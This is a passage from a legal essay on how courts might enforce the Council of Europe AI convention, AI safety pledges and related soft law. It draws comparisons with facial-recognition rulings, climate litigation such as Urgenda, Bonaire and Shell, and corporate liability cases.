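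The court declared parts of the pilot unlawful (Capsticks' *Key court judgment for police services considering automated facial recognition technology* (2020)). South Wales Police rewrote its policies and went back to using the technology, and other British forces have since adopted it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a comparable result under the national constitution in February 2023. A statute in the state of Hesse let police search linked databases, which they did with software from the American company Palantir, and a Hamburg statute allowed something similar. The court held that both statutes set too few limits on the data and methods the police could use. It relied on a right to control one's personal data, which it had derived in 1983 from the constitution's clauses on human dignity and personal freedom, neither of which mentions data. The court struck down Hamburg's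 provision and let Hesse keep a restricted version of its own until the end of September 2023. Hesse's parliament passed a new provision before then.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him a few days later, and a court fined him for not giving notice of his demonstration. By then Moscow had equipped more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia*. But Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the technology on him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or notify him.

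The European Court of Human Rights (2023) accepted his account anyway, because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly and the government had not explicitly denied using the technology. The same reasoning would help anyone who suspects that an algorithm influenced a decision when the agency keeps no records. The Court found breaches of Article 8 and of freedom of expression, since there was no "pressing social need" to use such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester. It awarded Glukhin €9,800 and his costs. By then, Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe and had passed a law against carrying out the Court's new judgments.

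Lena would also have a constitutional argument in the United States, where a treaty would probably not help her. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the state called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy constitutional due process and ordered the state to correct it and test it regularly. The formula was a simple statistical tool, but Lena could make the same complaint about an AI score that nobody will explain.

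### How climate cases turned aims into duties

In all these cases, an authority had done something to identifiable people. Many AI commitments instead concern risks that governments allow companies and other countries to create. The closest precedents are lawsuits that accuse governments of doing too little about climate change.

In December 2019, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court held that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 2, which protects life, oblige a state to act against dangers it knows about, including climate change.

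Neither article contains a percentage, and no binding treaty set one for the Netherlands, so the judges based the figure on other sources. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, had reported that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. UN climate conferences then repeatedly cited that range in non-binding decisions. The Dutch government had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011 and could not explain why a smaller one had become enough.

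The court followed a 2008 Strasbourg court judgment about Turkish trade unions, which held that judges interpreting a human right may look for common ground in international texts, including texts that are not binding or that the state concerned has not ratified. The court in *Urgenda* chose the lowest figure in the range and treated it as a minimum. This approach is the most useful part of the case for AI, because it allows a soft-law commitment to determine how much a binding right requires.

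The German Federal Constitutional Court took a different route in March 2021. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life but sets no measurable standard. Because parliament had based its climate statute on the Paris Agreement's temperature limit, the court treated that limit as the current meaning of Article 20a. An expert council had used IPCC estimates to calculate how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. Under the statute, the country would use up most of that amount by 2030, and the cuts needed afterwards would be steep enough to restrict almost every kind of freedom. The court held that the statute violated young people's fundamental rights because it did not regulate the cuts after 2030 in enough detail.

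Three years later, in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the Strasbourg court ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endangered them. It found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had breached Article 8. According to Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, an annual review from the Grantham Research Institute in London, governments must now quantify a national carbon budget or an equivalent and set targets consistent with 1.5°C of warming. The judges gave states little freedom over whether to have such targets but a wide choice of ways to meet them. The one dissenter, Judge Eicke, thought the majority had gone well beyond what the text of the convention could support.

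In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. It concluded that states must take stringent measures against emissions and do not have unlimited discretion over the national targets they set under the Paris Agreement. It treated 1.5°C, rather than "well below 2°C", as the agreement's main goal because the parties had settled on it in later conference decisions. According to Setzer and Higham, 141 states voted in May 2026 for a General Assembly resolution welcoming the opinion, and eight voted against, including the United States and Russia.

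The Hague District Court used both rulings in January 2026, after Greenpeace sued the Dutch state on behalf of the roughly 26,000 inhabitants of Bonaire, a low-lying Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. The judges asked whether the state's climate measures as a whole met Article 8, and they used standards that countries had agreed at the UN to decide what was enough. They therefore did not need to apply the Paris Agreement directly, which the French Conseil d'État had refused to do.

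The Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change* describes several ways the Netherlands fell short of those standards. Dutch law set no binding target for 2030, and the government had less than a 5% chance of meeting its non-binding one, a 55% cut in emissions from 1990. The government also could not show how its target related to the 43% global cut from 2019 that UN members had agreed was necessary. It still had no coherent plan to help Bonaire adapt, although it had known for three decades that the island was especially vulnerable. The court also found discrimination, because the government had protected people in the European Netherlands earlier and more systematically.

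In *Greenpeace Netherlands v. the State of the Netherlands* (2026), the state objected that the Netherlands was already doing more than many other countries. The Hague District Court answered that the UN climate system deliberately makes each country responsible for a share of the problem, according to its means and past emissions.

Despite these famous victories, claimants lose more often than they win. Setzer and Higham count 49 cases since 2015 in which a country's highest court ruled on a challenge to the government's overall climate policy. Claimants got a positive outcome in 18 (37%). Among all 215 climate cases against governments that reached a highest court, more than half of the outcomes favored climate action. That larger group includes disputes over single projects and permits, which are easier for judges to decide than challenges to a country's whole policy. Success rates are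 high in South and Southeast Asia, where many constitutions protect the environment, and low in North America.

### Who may sue

Individuals normally have to show that a measure affects them personally. Bridges could do this because the police had scanned his face, even though the software deleted the image almost at once. In the SyRI case, two writers failed because nothing suggested that the system had processed their data. The court still heard the case because the Dutch Civil Code lets associations sue to protect a general interest, and it found that four of the organisations qualified.

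Such rules matter a great deal for AI because people can hardly prove a connection to a scoring system if the authorities never tell them it scored them. If only individuals could sue, the systems kept most secret would be the hardest to challenge.

The Dutch courts applied the same rule in the Bonaire case. According to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. The Netherlands*, they admitted Greenpeace's claim but rejected the separate claims of eight residents because Greenpeace already represented their interests. Germany's Constitutional Court did the opposite, hearing the young claimants and turning away two environmental associations.

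The Strasbourg court does not usually let associations complain on behalf of the public. It made an exception in *KlimaSeniorinnen* but rejected the claims of four women who had not shown that they were personally in enough danger. The judges based the exception on the special nature of climate change, so an association concerned about AI cannot count on the same treatment.

On the same day, the Strasbourg court dismissed a case brought by young people in Portugal against their own country and 32 others. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state generally owes duties only to people within its jurisdiction, and the court refused to extend those duties to everyone a state's emissions might harm. A person in Lisbon harmed by an AI system built in Paris would face the same obstacle in a claim against France, and would have to argue instead that Portugal had failed to protect her.

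### What courts order, and what governments do next

Courts get the quickest results when they remove a system's legal basis. SyRI lost its legal basis on the day of the judgment, and the government did not have to design anything to comply. A declaration like the one in *Bridges* leaves more to the authority, which can continue using the system once it has fixed the defects.

Courts have a harder time making a government produce something. The German court set a deadline of the end of 2022 for new climate rules. The government moved within weeks, and by the summer of 2021 parliament had raised the 2030 emissions reduction target from 55% to 65% and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045. The federal election due that September probably helped. Parliament loosened parts of the statute in 2024.

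*Urgenda* is a rare case in which a court set a numerical target and a deadline, and the result is known. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5% below their 1990 level, so the state narrowly complied. It had closed a coal-fired power station early, but it also benefited from a mild winter and the pandemic, and emissions rose again the following year.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges let Switzerland choose its measures under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's governments. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough. The committee did not close the case, and in March 2025 it asked Switzerland for more information on how its targets met the court's requirements.

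The Bonaire court ordered the state to put binding emission targets for the whole economy into law within eighteen months, and to draw up an adaptation plan that the government can implement by 2030. It prescribed no figures, as Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) notes. This is probably because the Supreme Court had held in *Urgenda* that judges may not order parliament to pass a law with particular content. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls this kind of order "dialogue-oriented". Such an order is easier to defend than the one in *Urgenda*, but a government can comply with it by setting a weak target.

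The government appealed in April, but the order applies in the meantime. In July 2026, six months after the judgment, an investigation by the Dutch broadcaster NOS found that the government was not taking measures to carry out the order (Quell 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*). The state also asked the appeal court to suspend the order. On 24 November the court largely refused, so the targets must be in law by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*).

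The appeal court did let the government leave out international aviation and shipping, because Greenpeace had deliberately not asked for an order covering those emissions and the lower court should therefore not have included them (Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026)). The government wrote to parliament about the ruling and the rest of the appeal on 4 December (Dutch government's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026)).

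### Could AI claimants do the same?

Lena can point to a decision about herself and a score that nobody has explained. The reasoning in the SyRI case already covers most of that complaint, so she does not need the climate cases. Those cases matter to someone who wants a court to order a government to regulate AI more strictly, for example because advanced systems could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids.

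That claimant would have no equivalent of the 25% figure. Governments have agreed that AI should be safe, but they have not agreed on how much risk is too much or by when they must reduce it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but that threshold only determines which models face extra duties, not how safe they have to be.

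Climate claimants could also rely on IPCC reports. Governments approve the summaries of these reports line by line, so they can hardly dispute them in court, and in the Bonaire case the state did not deny that the island was already suffering from climate change. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its 40 members serve as independent experts, so a government could more easily distance itself from their findings. It could also point to disagreement among experts about how likely the worst outcomes are.

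A claimant might get further by asking a court to require procedures. The Strasbourg court's requirements for climate policy include setting a timetable, publishing evidence of progress and updating targets. A judge could similarly ask whether a government had assessed the risks of advanced AI, adopted a plan and followed it, without deciding how safe AI must be. In *Bridges*, the judges found that the police had broken the law by failing to check for bias, without having to decide how much bias would be acceptable. The argument is harder to make for AI because the Strasbourg court took its climate requirements largely from the Paris Agreement's system of national targets and regular reviews, while the AI convention only requires each party to report on its measures to the other parties.

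A claimant could also challenge a government for departing from its own earlier position, as the Dutch judges did when they asked why the state had abandoned its 30% goal. For example, a ministry might announce that no agency would use a scoring system that wrongly rejected more than one applicant in fifty, and then quietly drop the limit. The announcement would not be binding, but a court weighing the system under Article 8 could ask why the ministry now considered a higher error rate acceptable.

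## Claims against AI companies

Private companies build most AI systems, but only states and international organisations can join a treaty like the AI convention. States can still write rules for companies into a treaty. A 1992 convention on oil pollution, for example, makes a tanker's owner liable for a spill even without fault, up to a limit. Governments have been much less willing to do this for human rights. A UN working group has been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2015 and has not finished.

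Someone harmed by an AI company usually needs a claim under national law, and an international text can at most support it. Claimants have sued companies for negligence, for misleading statements, and under an American statute on breaches of international law.

### Norway, Ukraine and the EU choose differently

Article 3(1)(a) of the AI convention covers public authorities and private actors that act on their behalf. If a contractor ran the scoring system for Lena's agency, her state would owe the same duties as if officials ran it. Article 3(1)(b) covers companies' other AI activities. Each party must address the risks from these activities, but it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time.

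Stoyanova compared the published drafts and concludes that the level of protection fell because the drafters decided to regulate private actors only indirectly. Before the convention was adopted, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. It wanted member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it.

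Only three of the 21 signatories have a declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway and the EU will apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the convention's principles, remedies and rules on risk management, to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures instead. The EU will apply the chapters through the AI Act, and only to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The convention covers a system's whole lifecycle, including design, but the EU's wording seems to leave out a company that develops a system in Europe without selling or using it there.

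Claimants in Norway, Ukraine and the EU would need legislation before they could sue a company for breaking the convention's principles. Norway's declaration is the strongest, but Norwegian judges cannot apply the convention until a statute enacts it. Ukrainian judges could apply a ratified treaty directly, but Ukraine's declaration contains no rule they could apply to companies.

### Negligence: the case against Shell

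Courts in most countries can hold a company liable for careless conduct that no statute specifically prohibits. To decide what a careful company would have done, judges may look at international standards that do not bind companies. The leading example is a Dutch climate case that the environmental group Milieudefensie and six other organisations brought against Shell.

In May 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers who burn its oil and gas, about 85% of the total, but Shell only had to make a serious effort to reduce those. According to *Verdict Climatecase Shell*, Milieudefensie's English text of the judgment, the organization could not directly invoke the right to life or the right to private life against a company, but the judges took those rights into account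 when they interpreted the unwritten standard of care in Dutch law.

The Dutch judges in the Shell case also relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a soft-law text from 2011 under which companies should avoid harming human rights and deal with the harm they contribute to. The judges acknowledged that the principles create no legal obligations, but used them because governments and businesses widely accept them. For the same reason, they thought it irrelevant whether Shell had endorsed the principles. An AI company that had never signed anything could face the same argument in a Dutch court.

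In *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (November 2024), the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order but kept much of this reasoning. It held that soft law, such as the UN principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, can help define the standard of care, and that companies like Shell therefore have a duty to limit their emissions even where no legislation requires it. The court rejected Shell's argument that only legislatures should make such decisions, because neither the Dutch nor the EU legislature had indicated that complying with existing climate rules was enough.

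Milieudefensie lost because the court could not determine what percentage cut this duty required of Shell. Scientists broadly agree that the world must cut emissions by 45% to limit warming to 1.5°C, but that figure is an average, and some countries and industries will have to cut more than others. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal bought elsewhere, the emissions attributed to Shell would rise while global emissions might fall. The court also doubted that an order to cut customers' emissions would achieve much, since Shell could comply by reselling less fuel and leaving that trade to competitors.

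For emissions from Shell's own operations, the claimants had to show that Shell was likely to breach its duty. Shell had promised investors that it would cut these emissions by 50% from 2016 levels by 2030, and it had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. The Hague Court of Appeal found no threatened breach, although Shell had weakened earlier targets. A voluntary target can therefore help a company defeat a claim.

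The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer mainly argued that the appeal judges used a broad standard to decide whether Shell had a duty, but a much narrower one, scientific consensus on a percentage emissions cut for a company like Shell, to decide what the duty required (Milieudefensie, 2026). The Supreme Court will not reconsider the evidence, only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons (Shell, 2026). *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (Chambers, 2026), a guide for lawyers, predicts that the advocate general's advisory opinion will come by early 2027 and the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

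Courts elsewhere in Europe have disagreed about such claims. In May 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice declined, according to Chambers, to set climate duties for companies in cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. A month later a Paris court held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers cause (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The French claimants had the advantage of a 2017 law that requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment.

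A claimant suing over AI would have the same trouble as Milieudefensie if she asked for a particular level of safety. The soft-law standards would help her show that a developer must take the risks to human rights seriously, but they do not set an acceptable error rate, and there is no scientific consensus on one. She would have a better chance if she complained that the company had skipped a step it should have taken. Under the UN principles, companies should identify and assess the harm their products may do. If the company that sold the scoring system to Lena's agency never tested whether it underrated disabled applicants, a judge could find that careless without deciding how accurate the system had to be.

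Lena would still have to prove that the carelessness caused her loss. She would need evidence that a properly tested system would have scored her higher and that the caseworker would then have granted the benefit. Her loss is also purely financial, and English and American judges rarely allow negligence claims for such loss against a company that has no contract with the claimant. She would do better to appeal against the agency's decision.

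People who suffer physical harm have an easier case and often don't need to rely on an international text. The parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT, pleading negligence and product liability under state law.

### The Alien Tort Statute after *Cisco*

For more than forty years, foreigners used the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 to sue in American federal courts over breaches of international law abroad. The statute gives those courts jurisdiction but does not specify which wrongs people can sue over. In *Sosa* (2004), the case of the abducted Mexican doctor, the Supreme Court held that judges could recognise a few new claims, but only for breaches of a rule with "definite content and acceptance among civilized nations". The doctor's unlawful detention for less than a day did not meet that test.

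A claim based on AI principles would have failed that test too. Governments agree that torture is wrong and roughly agree on what it is, but they have no comparable agreement on what makes an AI system transparent.

Later rulings narrowed the statute further for companies. In *Kiobel* (2013) the Court excluded claims about conduct outside the United States. In *Jesner* (2018) it excluded claims against foreign companies, in a case about a Jordanian bank that allegedly handled money for terrorist groups. *Nestlé* (2021) concerned six men from Mali who said traffickers had taken them as children to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. They sued two American companies that bought cocoa from such farms and gave the farms money and training. The Court held that general corporate decisions in the United States did not bring the claim within the statute.

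The claimants in *Cisco v. Doe* could get around several of these limits because Cisco is an American company and much of the alleged work took place in California. They were members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, and relatives of members who had disappeared. They alleged that Cisco designed a surveillance system called the Golden Shield, which analysed patterns of internet use to identify Falun Gong members, and that Chinese officials used the information to find and torture people. They also alleged that Cisco's engineers in San José maintained and expanded the system, and that the company later added video surveillance, which officials combined with facial recognition. An appeals court let the case continue in 2023.

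On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three, without a trial of the allegations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) holds that judges may not create new claims under the statute. The majority reasoned that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress and that suits over abuses abroad almost always affect foreign policy. It left open only the claims that lawyers of 1789 would have recognised, which concern piracy, attacks on ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct.

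One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, in which Congress did create a right to sue. The act covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture under a foreign state's authority. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this does not include people who merely help the torturer. The act also does not apply to companies.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She also wrote that everyone agreed the alleged conduct, if proven, would have broken universally recognised rules. So the claimants lost because nobody had given them a right to sue over torture, not because the prohibition of torture was too vague.

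The ruling also deprives claimants of leverage in settlement negotiations. Few had won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but the majority acknowledged that many had obtained large settlements, and it saw the end of such settlements as a gain in clarity for defendants. A company that supplies facial recognition to a repressive government now faces little risk from the statute.

Victims can still try an ordinary tort claim, in which they must prove under state or foreign law that the company wrongfully caused their injury. Villagers from Aceh in Indonesia accused soldiers guarding an ExxonMobil gas plant of torture and killings. After their claims under the Alien Tort Statute failed, they continued their case in Washington under Indonesian law. ExxonMobil settled in 2023, shortly before the trial.

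Canadian judges have been more receptive. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada, by five votes to four, let Eritrean workers go ahead with a claim that a Canadian mining company was responsible for forced labour. The workers relied on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, which is part of Canadian law without a statute. The parties settled before trial. Customary international law has long covered slavery and forced labour, but it does not cover AI transparency.

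### The pledges made in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later. The original sixteen included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

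The companies made these promises voluntarily, and the British and South Korean governments announced them. Nobody gave the companies anything in return, so a court would be unlikely to find a contract. A claimant would have to argue that a company misled the people who bought its products or shares.

Critics have accused several companies of breaking the commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British members of parliament and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but it sets no deadline for reporting on a new model and makes exceptions for sensitive commercial information,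 so Google would probably have won in court.

The complaint against xAI was simpler. By the Paris summit, the company had published only a draft, which covered future models but not those it was already selling. It promised a revised version within three months but published it late, in August 2025, which a judge could establish from the dates alone.

### Misleading customers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits such cases well. Under it, a company may be acting unlawfully if it tells customers that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it. The commitment must be one that "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The breach must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

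The promise to publish a framework by a certain date is firm and easy to check. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is less firm, because each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Even if the breach were clear, a claimant would have to show that consumers cared about the promise. xAI could argue that hardly anybody chooses a chatbot because of when its safety framework was published. The claimant would also have to show that the company mentioned the commitments in its dealings with customers, which signing them in Seoul does not prove.

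In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Private individuals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but many state laws let them sue over deceptive statements.

The best-known case about a company's ethical claims arose under Californian law. Nike had responded to reports of abuse in its Asian suppliers' factories by stating publicly that workers there earned fair wages and had safe conditions. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike for false advertising. In 2002 California's highest court held by four votes to three that these statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false. Nike settled the following year and paid $1.5 million to a group that monitors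 factories. Kasky did not claim to have lost anything himself, but since Californian voters changed the law in 2004, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the disputed practice.

Companies are easier to hold to precise statements than to vague ones. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals AI software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024 the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy. If it had advertised only "trustworthy AI", the attorney general would have had no specific claim to check.

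Lena cannot easily use any of these rules because she never bought the scoring system or saw its maker's promises. Her agency did buy the system, and it could sue the supplier for missing an accuracy requirement if the purchase contract included one.

### Misleading investors

Investors in the United States can sue over false statements, but they have to prove more than consumer regulators do. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

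Courts usually dismiss claims over vague promises at an early stage. Hewlett-Packard had publicly promoted its ethics code, and its shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the code. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that everybody follows it. An AI company would use the same defence if sued over a promise to develop AI "responsibly".

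After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued the company, alleging that it had published false accident rates while calling safety its priority. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. An AI company would face a similar risk if it reported completing a safety test that it had skipped.

Promises about the future are harder to sue over, because a company is allowed to change its plans. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards already in place. To win, an investor would have to prove that Anthropic never meant to keep the promise or misled people about whether it was keeping it, and an openly announced change is poor evidence of either.

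No court appears to have ruled on a consumer or investor claim based on the Seoul commitments.

### When a statute makes the pledge binding

California has made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not have to prove that anyone relied on the framework or lost money.

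The companies still write the frameworks themselves, so unclear wording can protect them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, so neither the Midas Project nor anyone harmed by the model could ask a judge which reading was right.

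## How clauses of the AI convention fare under each test

A company's safety framework becomes enforceable once a statute requires the company to follow it. Most countries that have signed the AI convention have no such statute yet, so a claimant there would have to start from the convention's own clauses. Five of these clauses come closest to what someone like Lena might complain about.

All five clauses place the duty on "Each Party", meaning a state or the EU, and none directly binds an agency or a company. They differ in their verbs, their qualifiers, and whether they describe a result a judge could check. Quotations are from the convention's English text, which has the same authority as the French text.

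| Clause | Verb | Main qualifiers | Who benefits | Is a result fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8, transparency and oversight | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | "adequate", "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" | Nobody in particular | No |
| Article 12, reliability | "shall take" measures "to promote" | "as appropriate", "could include" | Nobody in particular | No |
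| Article 14(2)(c), complaints | "shall adopt or maintain measures including" | "effective", "competent" | "persons concerned" | Partly, because people must be able to complain somewhere |
| Article 15(1), procedural safeguards | "shall ensure" | "significantly impacts", "effective", "in accordance with" applicable law | "persons affected" | Partly, because safeguards must be available but other law defines them |
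| Article 15(2), notice | "shall seek to ensure" | "as appropriate for the context" | "persons interacting with" AI systems | The notice is clear, but the state only has to try |

Lawyers on both sides will also use the Explanatory Report, a commentary of 170 numbered paragraphs that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention. The report states on its opening page that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation", although it may help readers understand the text, so judges are free to disagree with it. But many will consult it, because the Vienna Convention lets them use background material to confirm a treaty's meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

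Much of the commentary favours governments. According to paragraph 13, the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights or human rights obligations. They wanted to help states apply their existing obligations to AI. Under paragraph 20, a state can carry out the convention with guidance, circulars and other "non-legally binding measures", and administrative measures can satisfy any clause that mentions "measures". Paragraph 49 describes the principles in Chapter III, which include Articles 8 and 12, as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality".

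A lawyer for Lena's agency would quote these passages early. If a state can comply with a clause by issuing a circular, the drafters can hardly have expected that clause to give Lena a right she could enforce in court. Her own lawyer could reply that paragraph 20 also lists "judicial case-law" among the possible measures, so a court that developed better protection for people like her would be helping the state keep its promise.

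### Transparency, oversight and reliability

Article 8 applies to Lena's refusal letter only indirectly. The state adopts measures that put requirements in place, and only those requirements set out what the agency must do. A judge who wanted to apply Article 8 directly would have to write the requirements first.

The Explanatory Report gives an example that would suit Lena well. In sensitive fields such as healthcare and immigration, transparency could mean listing the factors that a system considers. But paragraph 61 describes transparency as "a question of degree", because even the designers of a system often cannot trace how it reached a particular output. States must also weigh transparency against trade secrets, privacy and national security. Oversight could range from regulators and audits to ethical guidelines and education programmes, so a government that had published an ethics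 code could claim to have done something under Article 8.

Article 8 might still be useful against a state that had done nothing. If no rule required transparency about automated scoring, a judge could find that this was not "adequate" without deciding what would be. But a claimant would probably get only a declaration that the state was in breach, and the agency would still not know what it had to disclose.

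Article 12 is weaker. The words "as appropriate" apply to the duty to take measures, so a state has a say in when it must act. The verb "promote" sets an aim but no level that a state must reach, and the measures "could include" requirements on quality and security but don't have to. The commentary on this article is mostly about technical standards and schemes for certifying that systems meet them.

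Suppose Lena could prove that the scoring system wrongly rejects one in five applicants with chronic pain. That would be strong evidence, but Article 12 sets no error rate to compare it with. She could use the same evidence to argue that the refusal was unreasonable or discriminated against her, which are arguments a judge would know how to assess. Courts are unlikely to apply Article 12 directly under any of the national tests. Of the neighbouring articles, only Article 13 requires less of states, since it merely calls upon them to enable supervised environments for testing AI.

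### Complaints and chatbots

Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI. Its second paragraph requires "measures to ensure" that relevant information about a system is documented and that affected people get enough of it to contest a decision. Subparagraph (c) omits that phrase and directly requires that people have "an effective possibility" to complain to the competent authorities.

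A judge can check whether people have a way to complain, but can't set up a complaints office where there is none. The "competent authorities" need not be courts and, according to the Explanatory Report, may include the national bodies that oversee the convention. The treaty paragraph containing this clause also supports the general duty to provide remedies, which applies only "to the extent remedies are required by" a state's international obligations and must fit its legal system.

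Lena gains little from subparagraph (c) because she can already appeal. It would be more useful to someone whose complaint the authorities had refused to hear. Suppose a regulator accepted complaints about automated decisions, and a new regulation then excluded complaints about benefit scores. A judge would only have to disregard the exclusion, much as the Dutch Supreme Court did with the smoking exemption for small cafés.

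Subparagraph (b), on information, fits Lena's complaint better but also has a weakness. It covers decisions that a system made or "substantially informed". Paragraph 102 of the commentary lets each party define that phrase, as long as the definition is consistent with human rights law. Her government could try to define it to exclude decisions signed by a caseworker, and a court would have to decide whether human rights law allowed that.

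Notice under Article 15(2) is the most concrete item in the convention, because anyone can quickly check whether a chatbot tells its users that it is a machine. The commentary lists chatbots on government websites as a likely case for notice. It excludes situations where the use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the purpose, as in some police work.

A court could probably apply this clause if the verb were "shall ensure". Because it is "shall seek to ensure", a government that has instructed its agencies to give notice can argue that it tried, even if half of them ignored the instruction. The European Commission lists this kind of notice as common to the convention and the AI Act. The Act is stricter, because it requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Neither text would help Lena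 here, because her caseworker used the scoring system and she never interacted with it.

### The argument over Article 15(1)

Article 15(1) is the most useful clause for a claimant. It requires each party to ensure that "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" are available to people when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights.

Lena's lawyer could begin with the verb in Article 15(1). Most clauses in the chapters on principles, remedies and risks require states to adopt measures aimed at a goal, but Article 15(1) doesn't mention measures and requires an outcome. States can choose how to provide the guarantees, but the people affected must end up with them. Judges who follow the Dutch approach accept this freedom if the required result is clear enough.

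The clause also names the people it protects and uses the word "rights". Judges know its subject well, since they regularly decide whether someone received reasons, a hearing and an unbiased decision. Swiss judges have directly applied a child's right to be heard, although that treaty clause also begins by addressing states. Lena wants the court to annul one refusal because nobody explained it or properly reviewed it, not to design an oversight system.

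The commentary supports her most strongly here. Under paragraph 103, when an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, effective guarantees should include human oversight, such as a review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the "necessary competence, training and authority". A caseworker who sees little besides a score hardly fits that description. Paragraph 18 lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

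Lena can also show that a human right is at stake. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of a Swiss woman who had lost her invalidity pension. It held that the right to a fair hearing covers disputes about such benefits.

The agency would argue that the phrase "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law" lets national law decide what guarantees she gets. In the Slovak brown bear case, a similar reference to national law defeated direct effect. But according to paragraph 126 of the Explanatory Report, the convention's references to domestic law matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law does. If judges accepted that reading, a state could not use its own law to lower the standard.

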